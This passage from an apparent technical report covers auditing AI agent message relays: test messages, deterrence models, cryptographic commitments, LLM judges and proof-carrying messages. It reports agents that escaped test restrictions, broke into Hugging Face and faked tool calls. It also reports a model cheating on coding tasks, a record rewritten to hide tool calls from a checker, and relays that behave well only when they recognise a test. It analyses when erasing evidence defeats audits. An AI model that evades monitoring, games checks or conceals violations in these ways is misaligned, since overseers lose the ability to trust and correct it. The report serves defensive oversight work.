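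### Comparing entries with outside copies

An auditor who skips the fourth step and checks only the hashes, checkpoint signatures and inclusion proofs learns only that R has not changed the selected entries since it committed to them. These checks cannot detect an entry that was already wrong when R committed to it, no matter how many entries the auditor samples.

Ghosh demonstrated a related problem using two records of the same coding session. The agent could edit one, while a program outside the agent's reach signed the other. A script rewrote the editable record once, which hid two tool calls from a simple keyword checker, but the signed record still contained both.

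*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses a hypothetical agent that matches purchase orders with invoices and delivery records. If the agent reviews its own work, the only evidence is its own account. An outside firm that repeats the matching under fixed rules is certain to find a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. Inclusion and consistency proofs reveal whether an operator later edited the agent's list of exceptions.

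### Sending test messages

An auditor who cannot get copies from A or B can send test messages through relay R instead. The auditor runs an agent at each end and compares what it sent with what arrives. If R provides the log entries, the auditor can check those too. This approach exposes no customer's private messages and can work without R's cooperation.

An altered test message is good evidence against a relay, however unusual the test was. Clean test results support a conclusion about real traffic only if the relay handles test messages and real messages the same way. A relay that alters 10% of real messages but detects every test and leaves it unaltered will pass any number of tests.

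Partial recognition also weakens the result. Suppose R recognises 90% of the tests and never alters those. Then only 30 of 300 clean tests provide evidence about how R treats messages it doesn't recognise as tests, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. The auditor usually cannot correct for this because it doesn't know how many tests R recognised.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a relay may behave differently depending on the account, the request or whether it recognises a test. R might recognise a test by its new account, regular timing or repeated wording. One malicious router described earlier behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so an auditor who opened a new account for every 50 tests would never catch it. Another attacked only unsupervised agents on certain kinds of project, so a test would have to reproduce those conditions to catch it.

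R is less likely to recognise tests if A and B send them from their established accounts, mixed with ordinary orders. A and B could secretly agree on the test orders beforehand and give the auditor a commitment to the list, so that they cannot later dismiss an inconvenient result as a test. But a convincing test of a $100,000 order may require a real payment. If A and B will cooperate this closely, comparing copies of real orders is usually better, since R has no tests to recognise.

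Not knowing which tasks are tests may also influence behaviour. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical study, considers an overseer who can hide from an AI system whether a task is real. This may lead a misaligned system to reveal itself, or to behave as the overseer wants in case the task is real. A relay operator that suspects some orders are tests faces a similar choice.

### When rare audits can deter tampering

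An audit that rarely finds an alteration can still be useful if the prospect of punishment deters tampering. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to work out when this happens. In the model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it chooses the violation, it also decides how much effort to put into concealing it, for example by rewriting a command history or using a part of the system with weaker logging. The agent's provider commits to a random audit rule, which the agent understands correctly, and sets the penalties through the agent's training objective.

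Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn whether it faces an audit before it acts.
- The provider can increase the penalty beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

The reasoning is easier to follow with some invented numbers for R. Suppose a violation gains R an amount g, concealment costs c, and an audit then detects the violation with probability d. The penalty is S. If the auditor checks a share a of messages, the expected penalty is a × d × S, so the violation does not pay when:

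a ≥ (g − c) / (d × S)

Let R gain $400 by raising the price of A's order, with a penalty of $40,000 if an audit detects the change. R has three ways to do it:

| R's method | Gain after concealment costs | Chance that an audit detects it | Share of messages to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | $400 | 100% | At least 1% |
| Spend $100 on partial concealment | $300 | 10% | At least 7.5% |
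| Spend $350 to erase all the evidence | $50 | 0% | No share is enough |

If R can use only the first two methods, auditing 7.5% of messages deters it. Raising the penalty to $300,000 would lower the required share back to 1%. If R can also erase the evidence for $350, it makes $50 whatever the penalty, even if the auditor checks every message. If erasing the evidence cost $500, R would lose money. Gans and Holden state the general rule that no penalty or audit rate deters every type of agent if erasing the evidence costs less than the agent gains from the violation.

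Stricter auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to detect. If the auditor checks 0.25% of messages and R has only the first two methods, R does best without concealment and has a 0.25% chance of getting caught. If the auditor checks 1%, R does best to pay for concealment, and its chance of getting caught falls to 0.1%. An auditor who finds fewer alterations after increasing the audit rate therefore cannot assume that R is altering fewer messages.

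If R can pay to learn the selection beforehand, larger penalties no longer deter tampering. For example, R might pay $100 to find out whether the auditor will check an order, and raise the price only if the answer is no. Its expected profit is (1 − a) × $400 − $100, which is positive unless the auditor checks at least 75% of orders. The penalty doesn't affect this profit because R never tampers with an order that the auditor will check. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample after R has committed.

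### Applying the model to relays

Gans and Holden use the model to explain an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking because they wanted to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's grading program made no such check. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the agents' transcripts.

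According to Gans and Holden, evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, so the first condition held. But the expected penalty, disqualification, could only take away an agent's credit for the task. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed, so an agent that stopped would have earned nothing anyway. OpenAI had also fixed the grading program in advance, so it was worthwhile for the agents to learn how it worked.

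*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident differently, also finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. It suggests that decoy data, which reveal an attack when someone uses them, could deter agents without adding to that incentive. But the model assumes the chance of detection is known, so it does not cover agents that are unsure whether any decoys exist.

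For a relay, the first condition depends largely on who holds the evidence. R can easily rewrite a log that only it holds, but it cannot erase A's signed order, B's copy or a checkpoint that outside witnesses have signed unless those parties help or someone breaks into their systems. A and B must also keep their copies until the audit is over. If they delete them after 30 days and the auditor arrives after 60, the auditor will have no copies from A or B to compare with R's log.

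The third condition is harder to meet with a company than with an AI agent. A provider can write any penalty into an agent's training objective, though Gans and Holden note that this may not change the agent's preferences. A and B can penalize R only through its contract, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If R could pay at most $20,000 in the example above, the auditor would have to check 15% of messages instead of 7.5%.

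Experiments suggest that announcing a review can influence AI agents, but not reliably. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 22. It cheated on eight when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, six when told that a person would review the work, and one when told not to use the usual form of cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that a threat of review deterred only one of the models in its main test, while a stated rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The agents in these experiments were not relaying messages, but the results are relevant to relays that use a language model to decide what to pass on. For those relays, an explicit instruction not to alter messages may prevent more alterations than a warning about audits.

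## How can messages be audited without being made public?

A log can hold commitments instead of messages. A commitment is a short value that ties the log to one exact message without revealing it. Anyone who holds the message can later open the commitment to reveal all or part of the message to an auditor. Cryptographic proofs can also establish simple facts about a message that remains secret. These methods hide the text but not traffic patterns, and an auditor who never sees the text cannot judge what it meant.

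### Why a bare hash gives the price away

A commitment should be binding, meaning that whoever made it cannot later open it to a different message, and hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the message from the commitment alone. A hash of A's order is binding because finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible, but it is not hiding if the order is easy to guess.

Suppose a competitor sees the hash of the order for 400 units at $12.50 and knows everything in the order except the price. The competitor can hash the same text with every price from $0.01 to $100.00 and see which hash matches. That takes 10,000 attempts, which a laptop can make in well under a second. If the competitor also has to guess the quantity (up to 1,000 units) and the second when A sent the order (within a known hour), there are 36 billion candidates. A modern graphics card can test them all in about a minute.

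The remedy is a salt, a long random value that A adds before hashing:

c = H(s, m)

Here m is the order and s is the salt. With a 128-bit salt, the competitor would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 salts for each price. To open the commitment, A reveals s and m, and the auditor recomputes c. Until then the salt must stay secret, because anyone who obtains it can again test possible prices against c. In *PCM*, the service that keeps the log gives each salt only to the agent whose tool call it protects.

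A's signature on the plain text would leak the price too, since anyone with A's public key can try possible prices until one matches the signature. If outsiders can read the log, A should sign the commitment instead.

Salts also make copies harder to compare. If A, R and B each choose its own salt, their hashes of the same order will all differ. The simplest solution is for A to send its salt with the order, so that all three can compute the same hash.

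### Opening one field at a time

An auditor who is checking prices rarely needs customers' names. If A commits to the whole order at once, it has to reveal everything or nothing. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out an internet standard that commits to each field separately. A's order might look like this:

```
Signed by A:      {"from": "A", "to": "B", "number": 5, "_sd": [h1, h2, h3]}

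Kept separately:  ["salt 1", "price", "12.50"]          has hash h2
                  ["salt 2", "units", "400"]            has hash h3
                  ["salt 3", "customer", "M. Okafor"]   has hash h1
```

To reveal the price, A gives the auditor the signed part and the price line. The auditor verifies the signature, hashes the line and looks for the result in the list. The other two hashes reveal neither the names nor the values of their fields.

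Each field needs its own salt. If all three shared one, an auditor who received the price line and its salt could test likely customer names against h1. The parties don't need a canonical form for these lines, because each hash covers the exact encoded text that A produced.

Anyone who holds the order can remove a line without breaking the signature. R could use this to hide a payment condition from B. Fett and colleagues forbid hiding any field that is critical to a document's validity, and require recipients to check that every field they need to judge validity is present. A and B should treat the payment condition as critical. An auditor should also specify in advance which fields it expects to see.

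The number of hashes can also reveal information. If only orders from favoured customers include a discount, an extra hash shows which customers are favoured. The standard recommends adding decoy hashes, which match no field.

A disclosure can't be taken back. *PCM* points out that an opened value in a signed message is also attributable, so an auditor could show it to others as proof of what the sender wrote. The access terms therefore need to limit what the auditor may keep and share.

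### Keeping the content in encrypted form

Someone still has to store the messages, because a commitment does not contain the text. The operator can encrypt each message to its owner, as Sello does with receipts. Alternatively, it can encrypt each message under a separate key, as Agent Flight Recorder does, so that an auditor can open only three events out of a thousand. *Notarized Agents* also suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as a second recipient, who could read them without the owner's help, but nobody has built this.

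Encryption alone may not bind the operator to a single message. With some widely used methods, a dishonest operator can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to $12.50 under one key and $13.50 under another. The auditor should therefore check the decrypted text against a commitment in the log.

### Proving facts about a hidden price

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway through which one agent can prove to another that an amount is within a limit. It uses a Pedersen commitment:

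C = vG + rH

Here v is the price in cents and r is a random number that serves as a salt. G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily add these points and multiply them by whole numbers, but cannot feasibly find which number produced a given multiple.

Suppose the buyer's policy allows at most $15.00 a unit. The auditor computes 1,500G − C, which is a commitment to the difference between the limit and the hidden price. For a price of $12.50, that difference is 250 cents. A then proves that both the price and the difference lie between 0 and 2^32, without revealing either. If the price were $16.00, the difference would be −100. The arithmetic wraps around, so −100 becomes a number far above 2^32, and the proof would fail.

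One way to prove a range is to write the number in binary and commit to each of its 32 digits. The prover then proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1, without revealing which, and that the digits together make up the committed number. In Gopalakrishna's tests, one such proof took 749 milliseconds to produce and filled 28.3 kilobytes. A more compact method called Bulletproofs produced a 608-byte proof in 6.2 milliseconds, and checking it took 1 millisecond. A limit check needs two range proofs, so its total time and size are probably somewhat higher than these figures.

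Combining proofs saves space and checking time. For sixteen 64-bit amounts, one combined proof took up 928 bytes instead of 10,752 and took 13.7 milliseconds to check instead of 28.5. Producing it took about 173 milliseconds, which would be acceptable for a periodic audit but slow if done for every message.

Pedersen commitments also let an auditor check that two hidden prices are equal. Suppose A and B commit to their copies with different random numbers:

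C_A − C_B = (v_A − v_B)G + (r_A − r_B)H

If the prices match, the first term vanishes. A and B can then give the auditor the number d = r_A − r_B, and the auditor checks that C_A − C_B equals dH. If R raised the price on the way, no one could feasibly find a d that passes. The auditor learns that the prices match but not what they are. If v is a hash of the whole order instead of the price, the same check covers every word.

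Proofs can also cover a message's format. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, describe a system that proves to an outside auditor that messages have the right form, and how many there are of each type. So far, each message can be at most 64 bytes long and contains only its type, one of eight, so A's order would not fit.

The system also publishes an unsalted hash of each message, which does not protect messages that are easy to guess. If there are only eight possible messages, anyone could hash all eight and see which one matches. Jing and Qi argue that publishing the hashes is safe because hashes are one-way, but that does not prevent this kind of guessing.

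All these proofs are about the committed value, which may not be the true one. R could deliver $13.50, commit to $12.50 in its log and prove that the logged price is within the limit. Gopalakrishna proposes tying each proof to an attestation of the program that read the value, but has tested this only with a mock attestation service that provides no real security. For A's order, comparing R's commitment with A's and B's is a more practical safeguard.

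Proofs of this kind also need rules that reduce to arithmetic, such as "the price is at most $15.00". A rule like "the reply was suitable for this customer" doesn't qualify. A language model could judge suitability, but proving that a model with 13 billion parameters ran correctly once takes about 15 minutes, according to a figure Gopalakrishna cites.

### Deleting a message from a log that only grows

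A's order may name a customer, who may have a right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to have that information erased. If the name is in the log itself, deleting it breaks the hash chain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, considered the same conflict for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines apply to other logs only by analogy, but the legal rights behind them do not depend on the technology.

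The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse. If nobody planned for deletion, an operator may have to delete an entire blockchain. The guidelines recommend keeping personal data elsewhere and recording only a proof that it existed. What remains after deletion depends on the form of that record:

| What stays in the log | What the operator deletes | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted message | The key | Personal data while the key exists; then unreadable, unless the key leaked or someone breaks the encryption |
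| Hash without a salt | The message | Generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain |
| Salted hash | The message and the salt | Personal data while the salt exists; then it should no longer be linkable to the message, if the salt was random and never leaked |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The message and the random number | Useless to anyone trying to recover or recognise the data |

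In one passage, the guidelines accept a hash made with a secret key as proof that data existed, but in another they advise against recording personal data in hashed form. A perfectly hiding commitment is therefore the safer choice under them.

A Pedersen commitment is perfectly hiding. For every possible price, some random number would produce the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about the price, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find those other random numbers. A large quantum computer could find them, so old Pedersen commitments would still hide the price but would no longer prove it. Salted hashes do not have this weakness, which matters for records that must serve as evidence for decades.

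Deletion by R also achieves little if A and B keep the text and the salt, because either could still match the commitment to the customer. Every party that receives a copy therefore has to delete it after an erasure request, unless the law allows that party to keep it.

### Marking a redaction

Suppose R deletes the customer line and its salt from order 5. The log entry does not change because it contains only commitments, so every hash and checkpoint still verifies, and the auditor can still open the price. But the auditor can no longer open the customer's name, and cannot tell whether R deleted the line to hide something.

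R can distinguish the two cases by adding a redaction notice as a new entry. The EDPB accepts a similar method for some corrections, in which a later transaction cancels an earlier one that stays visible. The notice should give the entry number, the hash of the deleted field, the legal reason and the date, but not the deleted information. Someone other than R, such as the company that received the customer's request, must also sign it so that R cannot invent a notice.

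A redaction notice is an ordinary entry, unlike the tombstones in Sharif's log format. The next checkpoint therefore covers it, so R cannot later change the recorded reason without being noticed.

R must log the notice before the auditor draws a sample, just as it must commit to its log first. An auditor could apply these rules:

| What the auditor finds | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Content missing; an outside party signed a notice, and R logged it before the draw | Marked redaction, reported separately |
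| Content missing; only R signed the notice | Failed check, unless R produces the original request |
| Content missing; no notice, or one logged after the draw | Failed check |
| Content present but does not match the commitment | Evidence of alteration |

The auditor should also check which orders R has redacted. If R has redacted 1% of all orders but 20% of the disputed ones, the auditor has reason to examine the original requests, even if every notice has a valid signature.

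### What an auditor loses without the content

Bindschaedler and colleagues separate checks that need only the log record from checks that need the message itself. Without the message, an auditor can still confirm that entry 5 existed at a certain checkpoint and has not changed since. If A, R and B used the same salt, the auditor can also compare their three commitments, which all match only if the parties committed to the same text.

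If R's commitment differs from A's and nobody has kept the text, the auditor can tell that the copies differ, but not whether R changed the price or added a space. The auditor also can't tell whether a permitted change, such as removing a phone number, followed the agreed policy.

Redactions also weaken conclusions from a sample. If 30 of 300 selected messages are legitimately redacted and the other 270 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the alteration rate is about 1.1%, compared with about 1% if all 300 had been checked and found clean. More importantly, the bound no longer covers the redacted messages, which R may have altered more often than the rest.

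The auditor can reduce this loss by comparing the copies before the deletion date and adding a signed result to the log. Later auditors would have to trust that comparison. R may also refuse to release content it still has, or the key to it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues call for a separate agreement on who stores the content and when an auditor can have it.

### What the traffic still reveals

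Hiding the messages does not hide who wrote to whom, when or how often. If A usually orders from B twice a week and suddenly sends 30 orders in a day, a competitor may guess that the buyer is stocking up. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem. In Gopalakrishna's example, a burst of limit checks would reveal that a firm is trading.

Separate disclosures can be linked as well. If A shows the price to one auditor and the customer's name to another, the two can compare signatures and learn that both belong to order 5. Fett and colleagues suggest giving each recipient a separately signed version of the document with fresh salts. That makes auditing harder, because an auditor needs extra evidence that the versions describe the same order.

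Identifiers may themselves be personal data. According to a consultation report from the EDPB (2026), respondents questioned whether public keys should count. The final guidelines treat a user's public key as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, and they limit how long identifiers, as well as content, can be stored. An agent's key could fall under this rule if the agent acts for one individual.

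Operators can pad messages to a standard length or send them in batches, though Gopalakrishna did not test either measure. Batching also keeps new messages out of the log for longer. Sending messages on a fixed schedule would help with both privacy and completeness. If A sends one message every minute, using dummies that look the same from outside when it has no real message to send, an observer learns nothing from the timing, and the dummies also serve as the heartbeats described earlier. However, R would have to carry and log 1,440 messages a day even if A placed only two orders.

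## What can be checked when a relay rewrites natural language?

If a relay is allowed to summarise, translate or reword messages, an auditor can still check that details the parties agreed to keep unchanged, such as the price, match exactly. Deciding whether the rest still means the same takes judgement, and automated judges miss many omissions and raise too many false alarms to audit a large log by themselves. The most reliable safeguard is to keep the sender's signed original and deliver it with the rewritten version.

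### Why hashes stop helping

Suppose R may put A's order, "400 units at $12.50, delivery by Friday if payment clears", into its own words. B might receive either of these:

- "Please supply 400 units at $12.50 each. We need them by Friday, provided our payment has cleared."
- "400 units at $12.50, delivery by Friday"

The longer version is harmless and the shorter one drops the payment condition, but both have different hashes from A's text. If R rewrites every message, every hash comparison fails, so the auditor can't use a failed comparison to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

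Counting the changed characters would be misleading here, because the harmful version only drops the original's last 18 characters, while the harmless one rewords most of the sentence. A canonical form doesn't solve the problem either. It removes differences that the parties can list in advance, such as spacing, but nobody can list every way to word an order.

### Four levels of guarantee

An auditor can ask for one of four guarantees, listed here from strongest to weakest:

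| Guarantee | What the auditor can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | B received exactly what A sent | The message itself may be false |
| Original kept, with a signed record of the change | What R received, what it sent on, and who made the change | The change may be wrong, and someone has to read both texts to find out |
| Agreed fields identical, other text free | The price, quantity and other listed fields match | R may change anything outside those fields |
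| Meaning judged similar | A person or a model found no important difference | The judge may be mistaken |

Keeping the original text ranks above matching fields because an auditor who has both the original and the rewrite can check any detail later, including one that nobody thought to put in a field. The signed records of changes that Guan proposes in AEX belong at this level.

R can often provide several of these guarantees at once. If R attaches A's signed order to its own summary, B can read the summary and verify the original, and the contract can state that the original prevails when the two differ. This is harder if R's job is to remove personal data. In that case A can commit to each field separately, as in the previous section, so B can still verify the fields it receives.

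For the order, the agreed fields would be the quantity, price, currency, delivery date and payment condition. The condition needs its own field, because otherwise R could drop it and every listed field would still match. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a related check, in which a program tests whether the names and numbers in a model's text match the structured data the text is supposed to describe. This kind of check would flag a price of $13.50, but it could easily miss the dropped condition, because every remaining name and number is correct.

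Comparing fields also requires a program that recognises equal values in different forms. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote such programs for 52 kinds of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams makes no difference. General measures of similarity were poor substitutes. Even ratings from GPT 5.4 as a judge accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the field-by-field scores.

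### Checking claims in both directions

For text outside the fields, an auditor can split each version into claims and test whether the other version entails them. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used this method on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. A small language model compared each sentence of a summary with the trial record, and the summary's score was the share of sentences that the record probably entailed.

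A summary can get a perfect score on this test while leaving out almost everything, since the test covers only what the summary contains. The auditor therefore has to run it in the other direction too:

| R's version of the order | Does A's text entail it? | Does it entail A's text? |
|---|---|---|
| "400 units at $12.50, by Friday once payment clears" | Yes | Yes |
| "400 units at $12.50" | Yes | No, the deadline is missing |
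| "400 units at $12.50, delivery by Friday" | No, A's deadline was conditional | Arguably yes |
| "400 units at $13.50, delivery by Friday if payment clears" | No | No |

A strictly logical test in the second direction may pass even though R dropped the condition. Removing "if payment clears" makes the demand stronger, and someone who must deliver by Friday in any case must also deliver by Friday if payment clears. The auditor can catch the omission by listing "the deadline depends on payment" as a separate claim and looking for it in R's version.

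Models also make mistakes on individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best model disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the set of summaries, and the worst on up to 28.6%. Only one person labelled the sentences, so some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

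### Why judges miss omissions

An auditor can give a language model the original message and the relay's version and ask whether anything important changed, instead of testing each claim separately. This seems to catch added or altered facts much better than missing ones.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges detect missing facts as well as added or altered ones. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each summarising a conversation between doctor and patient. The notes in a pair were identical except for one error in one of them, which was either a missing fact or an added or altered one. Eight versions of a judge compared each note with the conversation. They rated the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing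 would give 50%.

An auditor has an even harder task because it sees only R's version, with no correct rewrite for comparison. When the judges assessed one note at a time, two of the eight flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct notes. The others flagged few notes of either kind. Asking the same judge eight times and combining the answers did not make the judge usable.

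Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has no specific text to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports the same weakness in a simpler task, where models had both the original and the shortened document. Models did worse when there were fewer omissions, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a single dropped clause. They did much better when a placeholder marked each removal. A and B could require R to mark every cut this way, though a dishonest relay would ignore the rule.

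Listing the facts first helps. For A's order, the check would take three steps:

1. List the facts in A's text, which are 400 units, $12.50 each, delivery by Friday, and a deadline that depends on payment.
2. Ask separately whether R's version contains each fact.
3. List the facts in R's version, and ask whether A's text supports each one.

Fox and colleagues tested the first two steps on the medical notes. A program that checked each fact in a separate request detected 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt that covered both steps detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods usually missed an omission when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

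An order is much shorter than a medical consultation, so a judge may do better on A's messages. Most of the judges also ran with reasoning turned off to limit cost. The weakness may be specific to models, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing draft messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. But the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of either kind, so human review isn't a complete solution.

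The auditor also needs a written rule for deciding which omissions matter. When two models graded the importance of medical facts without such a rule, their agreement was barely better than chance. Agreement was much higher in a later test with written criteria, although that test also used different models and facts.

### Translating the message back

If R translates A's order into German, an auditor who doesn't read German can have another model translate it back and compare the result with A's text. The auditor should arrange this translation itself, because R could return A's original wording no matter what it sent to B.

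Suppose the German text comes back as "delivery by Friday once payment has been received". A bank may receive a cheque days before it clears, so the difference could matter, but either translation may have introduced it, and the auditor can't tell which. A match isn't conclusive either, because the second model may infer the intended meaning of a faulty sentence and correct it.

Laban and colleagues used the same principle to measure how reliably models edit documents. They asked a model to make a change, such as splitting an account ledger into several files, and then to reverse it in a separate session. A perfect model would restore the original. After one round trip, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored between 94% and 97%. After ten, they had lost about a quarter of the content on average. The documents were long and the edits demanding, so there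 should be fewer errors with a one-line order, and newer models may also do better. But if the auditor's tool loses a few per cent of the content each time, it will have introduced some of the differences it finds.

### The cost of judging every message

Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR, the scheme that sends copies of a message over several routes, with a language-model judge that reviewed the agents' messages. In one deployment, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the agents used without it. MIRROR added no tokens because it compares hashes.

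The judge's accuracy also varied widely. In tests on AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks for building groups of agents, it reduced the attacks' success rate to almost zero. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, but in CAMEL it blocked 10.2% of them on multiple-choice questions and 40.9% and 44.2% on two sets of programming tasks. Part of its success against attacks in CAMEL came from blocking so many outputs. A false-alarm rate measured on one system may not hold on another.

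Judges can also respond to features unrelated to accuracy. When *VERITYGATE* asked a judge to choose between two texts, the judge picked the first one in 83% of calls. The judge, which had no access to the underlying data, also tended to choose fluent text with unsupported claims over text that a program had checked. An auditor who compares two versions should run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as undecided. The auditor's requests to the judge also have to bypass R, so that R cannot tamper with the review.

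### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when alterations are rare. Suppose R handles 100,000 messages and alters 100 of them. A judge catches 90% of altered messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones:

- Of the 100 altered messages, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 99,900 honest messages, it flags 4,995.

The auditor gets 5,085 alarms, and only 90 of them, or 1.8%, are correct. At two minutes each, a person would need about 170 hours to review them. In general, if R alters a share p of messages, and the judge catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of correct alarms is:

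pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The 90% and 5% are invented, but measured rates lead to similar results. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on finding faulty steps in written reasoning. The model o4-mini caught 92.0% of faulty examples and wrongly flagged 10.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught slightly more, 94.7%, but wrongly flagged 29.6%. The table applies measured rates to the same 100,000 messages, as if they carried over from those tasks to A's orders:

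| Judge | Altered messages found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| o4-mini on written reasoning | 92 | 10,390 | 0.9% |
| Medical notes, each fact checked separately | 25 | 2,697 | 0.9% |
| Medical notes, single prompt | 37 | 6,194 | 0.6% |

The total number of alarms isn't much help either. In the invented example, a relay that altered nothing would still cause about 5,000 alarms, only 85 fewer than the dishonest relay, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

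For half the alarms to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of honest messages. The auditor could add a second judge and keep only the messages that both flag. If the judges' mistakes were independent, that would leave 81 altered messages and about 250 false alarms. But two models reading the same ambiguous sentence will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

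A judge is more useful when alterations are common. If R altered 10,000 of the 100,000 messages, the same judge would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones. The judge can also help an auditor decide what to read first, as long as nobody treats an alarm as a finding. Comparing the agreed fields takes less work than using a judge, and doing it first reduces the number of messages that need one.

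### How meaning drifts along a chain

A message may pass through several agents, each of which rewrites what it received. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how much information is lost this way. A model was given a brief with twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and restated it six times in a row, seeing only the previous version each time.

The results depended mainly on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps, whether it wrote ordinary prose or fixed fields. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61% to 82%. When the small model converted the brief into fixed JSON fields, it lost about 20% of the facts at the first step but fewer than 5 percentage points over the next five. In free prose, it lost nearly 22 points over those same five steps. It did best in prose when explicitly told to include every fact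 and copy names and numbers exactly.

None of the formats repaired mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name after the third step, the wrong name remained after the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains. Nothing else in the brief contradicted it, so later steps had no way to detect the error. If one relay changes $12.50 to $13.50, later relays will probably pass on $13.50 unchanged.

Agents that change the content as part of their job seem to lose more. Zeng cites a study of delegated tasks in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found drift throughout a three-step process that turned technical product reports into advertisements. The agents were not told to limit drift, and the later ones did not have the original report.

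A relay's instructions can affect how much it changes a message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment for telling agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", because this can hide drift that would otherwise occur. Zeng's agents were also told to preserve the whole brief, so their results are a good guide to relays with the same instructions, but not to relays told to make messages short or persuasive.

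An auditor should compare the final version with A's original, not only with the version one step earlier. If each of six relays kept 97% of the facts it received, every step might pass a lenient check, yet only 83% of the facts would reach B. Keeping each intermediate version lets the auditor find the step where a fact disappeared.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

*PCM* proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that puts important statements into a fixed form so that a program can check them against a log and no one has to judge prose. The protocol addresses the risk that A's own statement about what it did is false, rather than the risk that a relay changes A's words.

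The protocol depends on a signer, a service that the agent can use but not control. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent uses a tool, it asks the signer, which applies the operator's policy and records the decision in a Merkle-tree log that the agent cannot write to.
2. For important calls, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
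3. The agent writes a message with its request and claims, and attaches the relevant log records with their inclusion proofs.
4. The signer confirms which agent is asking, adds the time and a random number, and signs the whole message.
5. The receiver checks the signature, proofs and records, without having to contact the signer.

The current version allows only four types of claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed to prove it |
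|---|---|
| A software test passed | An executor ran exactly the named test command, and it succeeded |
| A named person approved a call | The signer recorded the approval, the request for it and the call it concerned |
| The agent reached a certain internet address | A network monitor recorded a connection, or an executor's web request succeeded |
| The agent wrote a certain file | An executor recorded writing that exact content to that location |

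Each claim is marked proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than the agent establishes it, and unproven if the evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report. It fails if it is malformed, its evidence fails verification, or the records don't support it. A receiver can still read an unproven claim, but should treat it as an unverified statement from the sender.

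The checks have to be strict because true records can support misleading claims. For example, the command "pytest || true" reports success even if the tests fail, so the protocol does not accept it as a test. An agent also names its own calls, so it could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve the read, and present that approval as permission for a refund. The checker therefore looks up which action the person approved.

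The protocol can also enforce limits on a request. A person approves a permission, and an agent can pass it on only with the same or narrower terms. If the buyer's manager approved orders of at most 500 units and a hidden instruction tricked A into ordering 4,000, B's software would reject the order.

### Ten false messages in 712

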